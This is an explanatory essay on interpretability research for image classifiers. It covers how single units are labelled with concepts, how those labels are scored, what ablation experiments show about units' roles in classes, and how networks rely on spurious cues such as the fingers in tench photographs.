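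The experiment shows that airplanes activate unit 150 much more than other objects do, but it does not show that a photograph that activates the unit is likely to contain an airplane. Suppose the balanced accuracy reflects equal error rates of 14.4 per cent on photographs with and without airplanes. In a set with one photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, two of which would show airplanes, the unit would exceed the threshold on an average of 1.7 airplane photographs and about 144 others. Only about one in 85 of the photographs above the threshold would then show an airplane.

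### Combinations, sentences and weighted sums

A poor match may also mean that no single concept describes the neuron. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended network dissection to combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. Trying every combination would take too long, so their program repeatedly extends the ten best descriptions by one concept and keeps the ten best results. They applied it to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another network trained on Places365, with a stricter threshold of the top 0.5 per cent of activations. The average IoU of the best description rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for combinations of up to ten concepts.

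Network dissection had labelled unit 106 of this network "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept description scored 0.17 and included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields. The unit apparently responds to most kinds of sports field, and "bullring" was the closest single word on the list.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent had a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent were polysemantic. The distinction depends partly on the vocabulary. One unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but they seem unrelated because the vocabulary had no entry for that feature.

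The rise in IoU overstates what the longer descriptions add. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn that making a description longer can raise its IoU artificially. On the same kind of network, they found that going from one concept to three raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the average share of the active region that the description covered rose only from 14 to 15 per cent.

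Both methods describe only a unit's strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a three-concept description of each. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers inspected 128 units across all five ranges and judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. For the weakest range, the search usually returned something like "black OR blue OR grey". It returned the same kind of description for untrained networks, so these labels are not evidence of what a unit has learned.

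Weak activations matter because there are so many of them. Oikarinen and Weng removed the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top 5,000 for 31 per cent.

They therefore describe a unit with a weighted sum that covers the whole range of its activations:

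a_k(x) ≈ w_1 P(c_1 | x) + w_2 P(c_2 | x) + …

P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x, taken from human labels or an image-text model. A fitting procedure chooses up to ten concepts and the weights that best predict the unit's activation, stopping earlier if another concept would add little. The weights are useful for units such as unit 136 in the last block of ResNet-50, which responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs. "Snow OR dog" would treat the two alike, whereas a weighted sum can give snow the larger weight. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations missed the dogs.

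Other methods describe units in free text. MILAN, a network trained to describe images in words, describes a unit from the 15 images that activate it most. In MAIA, a model that handles both images and text designs and runs its own experiments on a unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that such methods still concentrate on a unit's strongest activations and will describe units that may have no well-defined function. The approach has nevertheless spread to neuroscience, where *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses it to describe neurons in the visual system of monkeys.

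Since these descriptions take such different forms, Oikarinen and Weng compared them by prediction. A separate image-text model received only the description and used it to predict a unit's activation on 10,000 new photographs. The researchers measured the correlation between predicted and real activations. They then put the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each photograph. A score of 1 on this second test means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always using the unit's average activation. The averages for ResNet-50 were:

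| Kind of description | Correlation | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Single concept (network dissection) | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| Free text (MILAN) | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Single concept chosen by an image-text model (CLIP-Dissect) | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, from human labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, from an image-text model | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The test somewhat favours the weighted sums, because they are the only descriptions that were fitted to the whole range of activations. But even the best of them has a correlation of only 0.38, which means it explains about 14 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation. Oikarinen and Weng believe that much of the difficulty comes from the units themselves, which may have no simple description, though poor descriptions or a poor predicting model could also be responsible.

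### When a description is right

A description can fail by being too broad or too narrow, and some ways of scoring descriptions detect only one of these faults. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "pet neuron" and six photographs, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three and inactive on the rest. The table gives the scores of four possible descriptions:

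| Description | Share of active photographs that fit the description ("recall") | Share of fitting photographs that activate the neuron ("precision") | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" tie on recall, because every photograph that activates the neuron shows both. "Pet" also ties with "dog" and "cat" on precision, because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than all the other labels.

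Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a predictor of the neuron's activity, so their "recall" is the share of the neuron's detections that are pets, and their "precision" is the share of pets it detects. Most people would treat the neuron as a detector of pets, which swaps the two terms.

The problem with the paper's "recall" is practical. Perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. This measures only the first column of the table, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

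Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks for scoring methods. Both start with a unit, a description that fits it well, and a list of the images that contain the described concept. The missing labels test deletes about half of the list at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random images until the list is about twice as long, to imitate a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. To pass, a method's score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units, both in real networks and for simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly.

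Of the 18 methods tested, five passed:

- IoU.
- F1-score, which combines the two shares in the table and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.
- Correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the concept.
- Cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages first.
- Area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the two shares over a whole range of thresholds.

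Most of the others failed because concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images and a unit is active on exactly those 10. Deleting half of the concept's labels makes the description wrong about five images, but its accuracy drops only from 100 to 99.95 per cent, because it is still right about the 9,990 images where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive.

Correlation passed both tests on a random sample of images, but it failed the extra labels test when half of the images were chosen because they activated the unit most strongly, which is a common shortcut. Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but Oikarinen and colleagues have reservations about it because it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

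Even a sound score is only an estimate from a limited set of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far off the estimate can be. They noticed that labelling a unit is like training in reverse, because it searches for a human label that fits part of a network instead of a network that fits a human label. They could therefore adapt the mathematics used to predict how well a trained network will do on new data.

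Their result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen concept's true score is within 2r of the best score available on the list. If the score is accuracy, meaning the share of images on which unit and concept agree,

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of concepts on the list and n is the number of images. With 1,825 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, 2r comes to about 0.05, so the chosen concept is nearly as good as the best one. For IoU, only the images where the unit is active or the concept is present count towards n. If there are just 100 of these, 2r rises to about 0.47, which on a scale from 0 to 1 guarantees very little. A fine-grained label for a rarely active unit therefore needs a very large collection of images behind it.

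Yan and colleagues also tested whether labels are stable. They drew 100 new sets of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and relabelled each unit on every set. For each unit, they reported the smallest group of labels that accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs. In their examples from ResNet-50, network dissection gave fairly stable and concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect gave more varied ones, including abstractions such as "fostering".

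They prove a lower limit on the chance that the group contains the right concept, but the proof assumes that this concept is on the list and clearly beats the others. This guarantee would not have helped with the vertical rails. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same original images. A label can also be stable without being accurate, since a unit that responds to both snow and dogs could be labeled "snow" every time.

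Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often labelled units respond to other things. They studied the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier, which already had labels from an automatic method. For each label, they collected images from Google that showed the labelled thing and images that did not, and counted how often the unit's activation was above zero. Where a row lists several units, all of them had to be active at once:

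| Label | Units | Active on images that show it | Active on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation (the strip between two carriageways) | 43 | 96% | 85% |
| Buffet | 62 | 84% | 33% |
| Skyscraper | 22 | 99% | 55% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54, 63 | 95% | 29% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 26, 54, 63 | 81% | 13% |

Unit 43 responds to nearly every image of a central reservation, but it also responds to most other images, so its activity is almost no evidence that a central reservation is present. Raising the threshold to 40 per cent of the unit's maximum activation helps, because it then responds to only 20 per cent of the other images.

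Dalal and colleagues call these rates error margins, but they are not the chance that a detection is wrong. At a threshold of 20 per cent of its maximum activation, the buffet unit is active on 12 per cent of images without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12 per cent of buffet detections are wrong. The share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. If one photograph in a hundred shows a buffet, the unit would produce about 12 false alarms for each buffet present, and more than nine in ten of its detections would be wrong.

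The skyscraper rows suggest that a group of units can indicate a concept more reliably than any one of them. Dalal and colleagues expected this because they held that networks spread information over many units. Requiring all four units to be active cuts the false alarms from 55 to 13 per cent but misses about a fifth of the skyscrapers.

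## What a single neuron contributes to a class

A unit's functional role is what it contributes to the network's output. To find it, a researcher has to change or remove the unit and measure the effect on the output, because the unit's responses alone do not show whether the network uses it. For example, unit 150 in the VGG-16 scene classifier responds much more strongly to airplanes than to other objects. But when the network recognises a hangar or a runway, the later layers might give the unit's output almost no weight, or other units might supply the same information.

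The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes this distinction part of a definition. A part of a network represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

- Coactivation: the part is active on instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction.

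A part of a network represents addition, for example, if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot solve ordinary addition problems without it. Labelling methods such as network dissection test only the first condition. Researchers have disputed since 2018 whether units also meet the second, and much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things after removing a unit.

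### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that look most meaningful are also the most important. They measured class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others on average:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

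A unit's class selectivity is (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max), where μ_max is its mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_−max is its mean activation on all the other classes. For a channel, the activation is first averaged over all positions in the image. Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. If a unit's activation averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5.

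Researchers ablated units one at a time in three networks and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. The networks were a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, removing those units should have raised the loss most. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. The early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, too, ablating highly selective channels raised the loss no more than ablating the others.

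Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, were more fragile than networks trained on true labels. A network that does well on new images therefore seems to depend relatively little on any one unit. The researchers conclude that studying highly selective units, or constructing the images that activate them most, may be misleading.

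The selectivity index measures preference for a class, though, and is a poor measure of how selective a unit is for a concept such as "tree". Suppose a unit in a 365-class scene classifier responds equally to 100 classes that contain trees and never to the rest. It detects trees perfectly, but its class selectivity is only 0.57. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for such features. They also measured importance as an average over all classes, which can hide a large effect on a few of them.

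### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and counted the errors for each class. In one of their networks, an AlexNet trained on Places365, unit 115 in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered accuracy over all classes only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

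These figures are compatible because the overall accuracy is the plain average of 365 class accuracies, as each class has 200 test photographs. If the network went from recognising every photograph of one class to recognising none, and nothing else changed, the average would fall by 100 / 365, or 0.27 points. The 23-point fall for youth hostels lowers it by 0.06 points, and the 15-point fall for bedrooms by 0.04.

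The net loss of 0.2 per cent is about 146 of the 73,000 test photographs. The network correctly classifies 46 fewer photographs of youth hostels and 30 fewer of bedrooms, so on these rounded figures, two of the 365 classes account for about half of the net loss.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy. In their AlexNet, too, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. However, it did more damage to the class that each removal hurt most. No single removal in the three layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but removing any one of more than half the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. The largest drop for a class came from removing a unit that responds to waterfalls, which cut accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also hurt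 "fountain" and "hot spring".

Picking the worst of 365 classes somewhat exaggerates the effect of removing a unit, since some classes will lose accuracy by chance, and a 10-point fall is only 20 photographs. But chance would not explain why, in the examples that Zhou and colleagues inspected, the classes that lost the most accuracy fit what the unit responds to. A few classes gained slightly from each removal, and those showed no such pattern.

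Removing a unit does not always do the most damage to the class it responds to most strongly, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*. A unit could respond most strongly to bedrooms and still matter more for youth hostels, if the network has plenty of other evidence for bedrooms but not for youth hostels. Selectivity depends only on the unit's activations, while the damage also depends on the weights that follow and on what the other units contribute.

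### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau and colleagues extended the class-by-class test to groups of units in the VGG-16 scene classifier. They ablated each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn and measured the network's balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes. They ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered this accuracy on training photographs, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on photographs held back from training. Ranking and testing on separate photographs prevents a unit from looking important only because of quirks in the test photographs.

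The four units that mattered most for ski resorts were ones that network dissection had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The results of removing groups were:

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 others | 77.7% | 2.1% |
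| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

Balanced accuracy makes the losses look smaller than they are. If the network never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4 per cent means that it recognises 63 per cent of ski resorts. Under the same assumption, it recognises 28 per cent without the four most important units and 7 per cent without the top 20.

That assumption would be unreasonable for the network with only 20 units left, because it misclassifies almost everything and may well label many other scenes as ski resorts. The 77.7 per cent means that those 20 units retain most of the information needed to separate ski resorts from other scenes.

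The 20 units also contribute to classes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowers the all-class accuracy by 0.7 points, and losing one class completely could account for at most 0.27 points of that drop.

Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every class, each time with that class's own ranking of units. Removing the top 20 units reduced balanced accuracy to an average of 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar concentration in AlexNet. They removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

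In this layer, then, a class depends on a small group of units, about 4 per cent of the layer. This is a distributed representation, meaning that a pattern across several units carries the information.

Bau and colleagues also counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important units. Units that were important to many classes most closely matched the concepts used to describe them, as measured by IoU. Units that were important to only one class, or to none, were harder to interpret. This is probably because a detector for something like snow is useful for many scenes, whereas a unit that serves one class can respond to any mixture of cues that picks out that class, including mixtures that have no name. If so, highly class-selective units are less likely to match human concepts. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity predicted its effect on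 the worst-hit class better than its match to a concept did. They concluded that units that match concepts spread their contribution over many classes.

### What removing a unit leaves open

These experiments show that the network relies on the snow unit to recognise ski resorts, but they do not fully show what the unit does. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and they warn that an intervention also disturbs the rest of the system. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but permanently damaging it disrupts singing only temporarily. The sudden silencing upsets other circuits that can work without the region once they have recovered. In language models, removing a component can instead make its contribution look smaller than it was, because later components sometimes partly compensate for the loss.

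The size of an ablation effect also depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation hurt performance more than setting them to zero, even though the average might seem more neutral.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component supposedly does, then deriving predictions that would not follow from a rival explanation. If the snow unit supplies evidence of snow, removing it should make the network perform worse on snowy photographs of ski resorts but make little difference on summer photographs of the same resorts. It should also lower the logits of other snowy scenes. If the unit tracks brightness instead, removing it should affect performance on bright photographs whether or not they contain snow.

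### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation can also miss functions that several units share. If three units carry the same information, removing any one of them may change nothing, even if the network could not work without that information. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed how much selectivity a network learned in the first place. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (average class selectivity of the hidden units)

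A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. The researchers left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective for the network to classify anything.

With no selectivity term in its loss, a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57 per cent. A moderate penalty on selectivity reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60 per cent. With selectivity at 0.12, about a third of its normal level, accuracy was indistinguishable from the original. Accuracy fell increasingly far only when selectivity was below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at the largest, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about two points.

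A network could reduce this penalty without losing selectivity by moving it from single units to directions, much as a rotation hides a snow detector without removing it. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so most of the selectivity had been lost rather than moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same, so class information close to the output remained available along some direction even when single units no longer showed it.

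This exception matters because the bed and ski resort experiments both concerned the last convolutional layer. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a similar divide between early and late layers in ResNet-50. They compared removing channels from most to least selective with removing them in random order. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle parts of the network, while removing the most selective channels first did more damage in the last part.

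Ranadive and colleagues also asked why networks learn selective units in earlier layers if those units aren't needed. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first pass through the training photographs. Over the next few passes, it dropped back in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last ones. The selective units in the early and middle layers mattered more for accuracy during those first passes than later. Suppressing selectivity in these layers from the start made the finished network significantly worse, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They conclude that many selective units in a trained network are left over from early training, when they were useful.

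This partly conflicts with the results on Tiny ImageNet, where penalising selectivity throughout training improved accuracy. The two experiments used networks and datasets of different sizes, so selectivity early in training may be more useful for harder tasks. In either case, a trained network can do well with much less class selectivity than it normally learns, at least in its earlier layers.

### More recent tests of selective units

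Besides the study by Morcos and colleagues, Hu and colleagues cite *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) for the claim that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's importance to the task. That study tested something else. The researchers searched 35 trained networks for units that responded more to faces, bodies or scenes than to each of the other kinds of image, which is how neuroscientists locate selective regions in the brain. They then used each network's activations to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs.

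Leaving out the selective units had little effect on predictions of brain responses, and using only those units made the predictions much worse. The experiment did not measure whether the networks needed the selective units to classify images, so it cannot settle the dispute over ablation.

The word "selective" needs some care, because a unit's selectivity depends partly on the images researchers use to measure it. When Dipani and Ratan Murty switched to a different standard set of test images, they found very different subsets of selective units. In people, the corresponding brain regions responded to photographs in much the same way from one person to the next.

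*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network whose units lie on a sheet, with similar units close together, as in the brain's cortex. Suppressing the 10 per cent of units in its vision component that were most selective for faces impaired face recognition, which depended on this cluster rather than on regions selective for other categories. Artificially activating the face units biased the network towards detecting faces whatever the image showed. This shows that units selective for a category can help the network recognise it, but not how common this is, since grouping similar units may concentrate functions more than an ordinary classifier does.

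### Polysemantic units and shared work

Ablation is harder to interpret for polysemantic units, such as the ResNet-50 unit that responds to both snow and dogs. If removing that unit hurt the network's performance on both ski slopes and dogs, the result would not isolate the functional role of snow. The concept of snow might also survive the removal, because other units carry it.

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a larger number of features share the units. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how this changes as networks grow. They ran the same images through pairs of separately trained vision models and looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are pairs of neurons, one from each model, whose activations are each other's closest match. They reasoned that a neuron devoted to one common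 feature should appear in both models, whereas each model would mix features in its own way.

The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, across models with about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. At that rate, a network with 15 times as many neurons would have about four to seven times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total would fall to between a quarter and just under half of what it was. The Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest stayed less selective.

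Larger networks thus contain more neurons that are easy to describe, but these make up a smaller share of all neurons. Dravid and colleagues propose that the most useful features have their own neurons, while other features share neurons. If so, an account of a class based only on easily described neurons may capture its main features but miss more of the minor ones as networks grow. The matching is evidence about what neurons respond to, but it does not measure what they contribute to a class.

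Contribution decomposition starts from the output side. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculate how much each hidden unit adds to or subtracts from the output for a given image. The simplest version multiplies the unit's activation h_j by the slope of the output y with respect to it:

contribution of unit j = h_j × ∂y/∂h_j

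In the last hidden layer, the slope of a class's logit with respect to a unit's activation is the unit's weight for that class. In the toy classifier, the forest logit is −2s + 4t − b − 1. A photograph of a snowy forest fully activates the snow unit (s = 1), which contributes −2 to the forest logit. A list of the most active units would include the snow unit, although it is evidence against "forest".

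For deeper layers, the slope varies with the activations, so Melander and colleagues average it over ten steps along a path towards the network's actual state. They did this in ResNet-50 for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using the logit of the highest-scoring class as the output. At every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were, and many active channels had little effect on the output.

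They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that tend to act together. For the class "black widow", they took the two groups most closely associated with it and removed their leading channels, about 2 per cent of the total. The network's accuracy on black widows fell greatly, while its accuracy on other classes barely changed. Keeping only a selection of such channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and nothing else. Across ImageNet's classes, groups based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than groups based on activations, and fewer channels had to be removed to destroy the network's ability to recognise a class.

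This agrees with the ski resort experiment, but the groups were built only from positive contributions, so they leave out units that count against a class. Targeted removal also worked less well in a vision transformer than in convolutional networks. A group that contributes to "black widow" still needs a description, because its contribution measures its effect on the class but doesn't show which features, such as the legs, web or markings, produced that effect.

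### Do single units represent human concepts?

Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn some human concepts but argues that they probably do not store them in single units. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A unit represents a human concept only if it coactivates with the concept and has the concept's functional role.
2. The evidence that units coactivate with human concepts is weak.
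3. Removing units that seem to match a concept has little effect on the network's performance.
4. Networks do not need selective units in order to perform well.
5. So networks probably do not represent human concepts in single units.

The definition in premise 1 is reasonable, but it doesn't make clear how strong the functional role must be. Freiesleben first asks only that removing the unit should take away "or change" the concept's role in the prediction, but later, in the paper's closing challenge, asks for a network in which removing such units destroys that role. The bed unit passes the weaker test, assuming that the losses on youth hostels and bedrooms come from the missing information about beds. It fails the stricter test because the network lost only 15 points on bedrooms. A unit would fail the stricter test whenever a second unit carried the same concept, even if both were perfect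 detectors.

As evidence that units coactivate only weakly with concepts, Freiesleben points out that images made by activation maximization vary with the starting point and need a person to interpret them. In the original work on network dissection, even the best examples had an IoU of only about 30 per cent, and 4 per cent was enough to count as a match. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". The low IoU scores are less damaging than they look, because the method limits how high the IoU can be for many concepts. False alarms are a more serious problem. For example, the unit labelled "central reservation" also responded to most other images. But the ablation results support at least some labels. Bau and colleagues picked the four units whose removal most harmed the recognition of ski resorts, without regard to their labels, and the labels turned out to be snow, mountains,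 houses and trees. Meaningless labels would be unlikely to fit the class so well.

Freiesleben's case is weakest in its claim that removing units does little. Freiesleben cites the small changes in overall accuracy in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, but with 365 classes those changes would be small even if a unit were essential to one class. Freiesleben also calls the losses for single classes relatively small, though the paper gives them as about 8 per cent on average and 50 per cent in one extreme case. As a crude comparison, if AlexNet's accuracy of 50.6 per cent were spread evenly over the 256 channels of its last convolutional layer, each would account for 0.2 points. A loss of 8 points from one channel is large by that standard.

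Freiesleben also suggests that removing all 37 airplane units would probably reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes only slightly. This is a guess, and the group ablations make it doubtful, since removing 20 well-chosen units brought accuracy on the average class close to chance. The ablations don't refute it, because Bau and colleagues chose those units for their effect on a class rather than for a shared label. A direct test would remove every unit labelled "airplane" and measure the effect on classes such as "hangar" and "runway", separately for photographs with and without airplanes.

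The experiments by Leavitt and Morcos support the premise that networks don't need selective units, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a network may rely on a unit that it could have learned to do without. The experiments also concerned selectivity for classes, while the units that best match human concepts tend to serve many classes.

Some units respond to a recognisable concept and also affect the classes where that concept matters, which gives them more of a functional role than Freiesleben allows. However, the evidence gives little reason to think that any single unit is the only one representing a human concept, and for many units it is doubtful that the concept label is accurate.

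## What a learned class concept is

A class concept, the network's own version of a class, is easy to confuse with other things that share its name. ImageNet has a class called "tiger cat", and that name can refer to any of the following:

- What people mean by the words. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words, which defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat.
- How annotators applied the label. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that the photographs labelled "tiger cat" include striped pets, ocelot-like wild cats and a good many tigers.
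- The function the network learned, which assigns a class to every possible input, including images that look like pure noise.
- The part of that function that comes into play on ordinary images, meaning photographs like those in the training and test sets.

The learned function covers far more inputs than anyone can check. Each of the 150,528 numbers in an input to VGG-16 has 256 possible values in a standard digital photograph, so the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits. ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually measure accuracy, has 50,000 photographs. Freiesleben points out that even the best possible predictor has fixed answers only for inputs that can occur, so two networks could both match it on all of those inputs and still disagree on every other input.

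### Extension and intension

Philosophers describe a concept by its extension, the set of things that fall under it, or by its intension, the set of conditions for falling under it. In Freiesleben's examples, someone could define "metro" by extension, pointing to every metro system on earth, or define "tree" by intension, listing conditions such as growing roots and consisting of wood.

The extension of a class is the set of images that the classifier assigns to it. The intension is the rule that picks those images out. In the toy scene classifier, the rule for "ski resort" was 5s + 2b > 3t + 2, where s, b and t stand for snow, buildings and trees.

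A test set reveals only a small part of a learned class's extension, and many rules can fit that part. Suppose that 50 test photographs show wolves in snow and 50 show huskies on grass. One classifier responds to the animal's shape and another responds only to snow, yet both score 100 per cent. Thousands more photographs of the same two kinds would not distinguish the classifiers, but a single photograph of a husky in snow would.

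Two classifiers can even produce the same logits for every possible image and still work differently inside, like the toy classifier with a snow unit and the version that mixed snow with trees. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's internal steps. The two toy classifiers share a class concept because adding or removing snow in a photograph has the same effect on both. The two wolf classifiers have different class concepts, since removing the snow affects only one of them.

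### Sweaters, wolves and fish

Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes, and lists four kinds of feature it could use:

| Kind of feature | Example | Do people use it? | Does it hold outside the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | The shape of a sweater or a shoe | Yes | Yes |
| Likely cue that people use | Pleats, shoelaces | Yes | Usually |
| Likely cue that people do not use | Fine texture typical of sweaters | No | Usually |
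| Spurious | A colour or background that happens to go with sweaters in this dataset | No | No |

Any feature that helps to predict the label lowers the training loss, whatever its kind. Freiesleben concludes that networks may use all four kinds. They cannot rely on spurious features alone, because engineers routinely adapt trained networks to new tasks with little extra data, and quirks of the original dataset would not help with those tasks.

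A network may tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a well-known example of a spurious feature that Freiesleben cites from Ribeiro and colleagues (2016). Even if every label in its training data were correct, the network would have learned something other than what people mean by "wolf".

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a classifier that scores small patches of a photograph separately. The patches are 33 by 33 pixels in the largest version. BagNet gives each patch a score for every class, then averages each class's scores over all patches to get its logit. The correct class was among BagNet's five highest for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet test photographs. Because the logit is an average, anyone can see exactly how much each patch contributed.

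The researchers then collected the patches that gave the most evidence for particular classes. The patches for the tench, a large freshwater fish, often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. People who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera, so fingers predict the label well. BagNet identified grooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck, and book jackets by their lettering, which led it to confuse book jackets with printed T-shirts.

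In BagNet, the fingers count towards "tench" whether or not there is a fish in them. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would give a model of this type more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one would. Ordinary networks can use the relations between distant parts, so they might treat the fingers differently. Still, BagNet's logits had a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16. Covering the patches that contributed most to BagNet's classifications also reduced the confidence of four ordinary networks, though the deeper ones were less affected. These results make it likely that ordinary networks of the time also used the fingers.

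More recent classifiers also seem to depend on surroundings. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, cropped ImageNet photographs tightly around each object. The accuracy of EVA-02, the best classifier they tested, fell from 91 to 58 per cent. They suspect that accuracy fell partly because such classifiers were trained on whole photographs and are not suited to small, tight crops, so the loss of context may not explain the whole drop.

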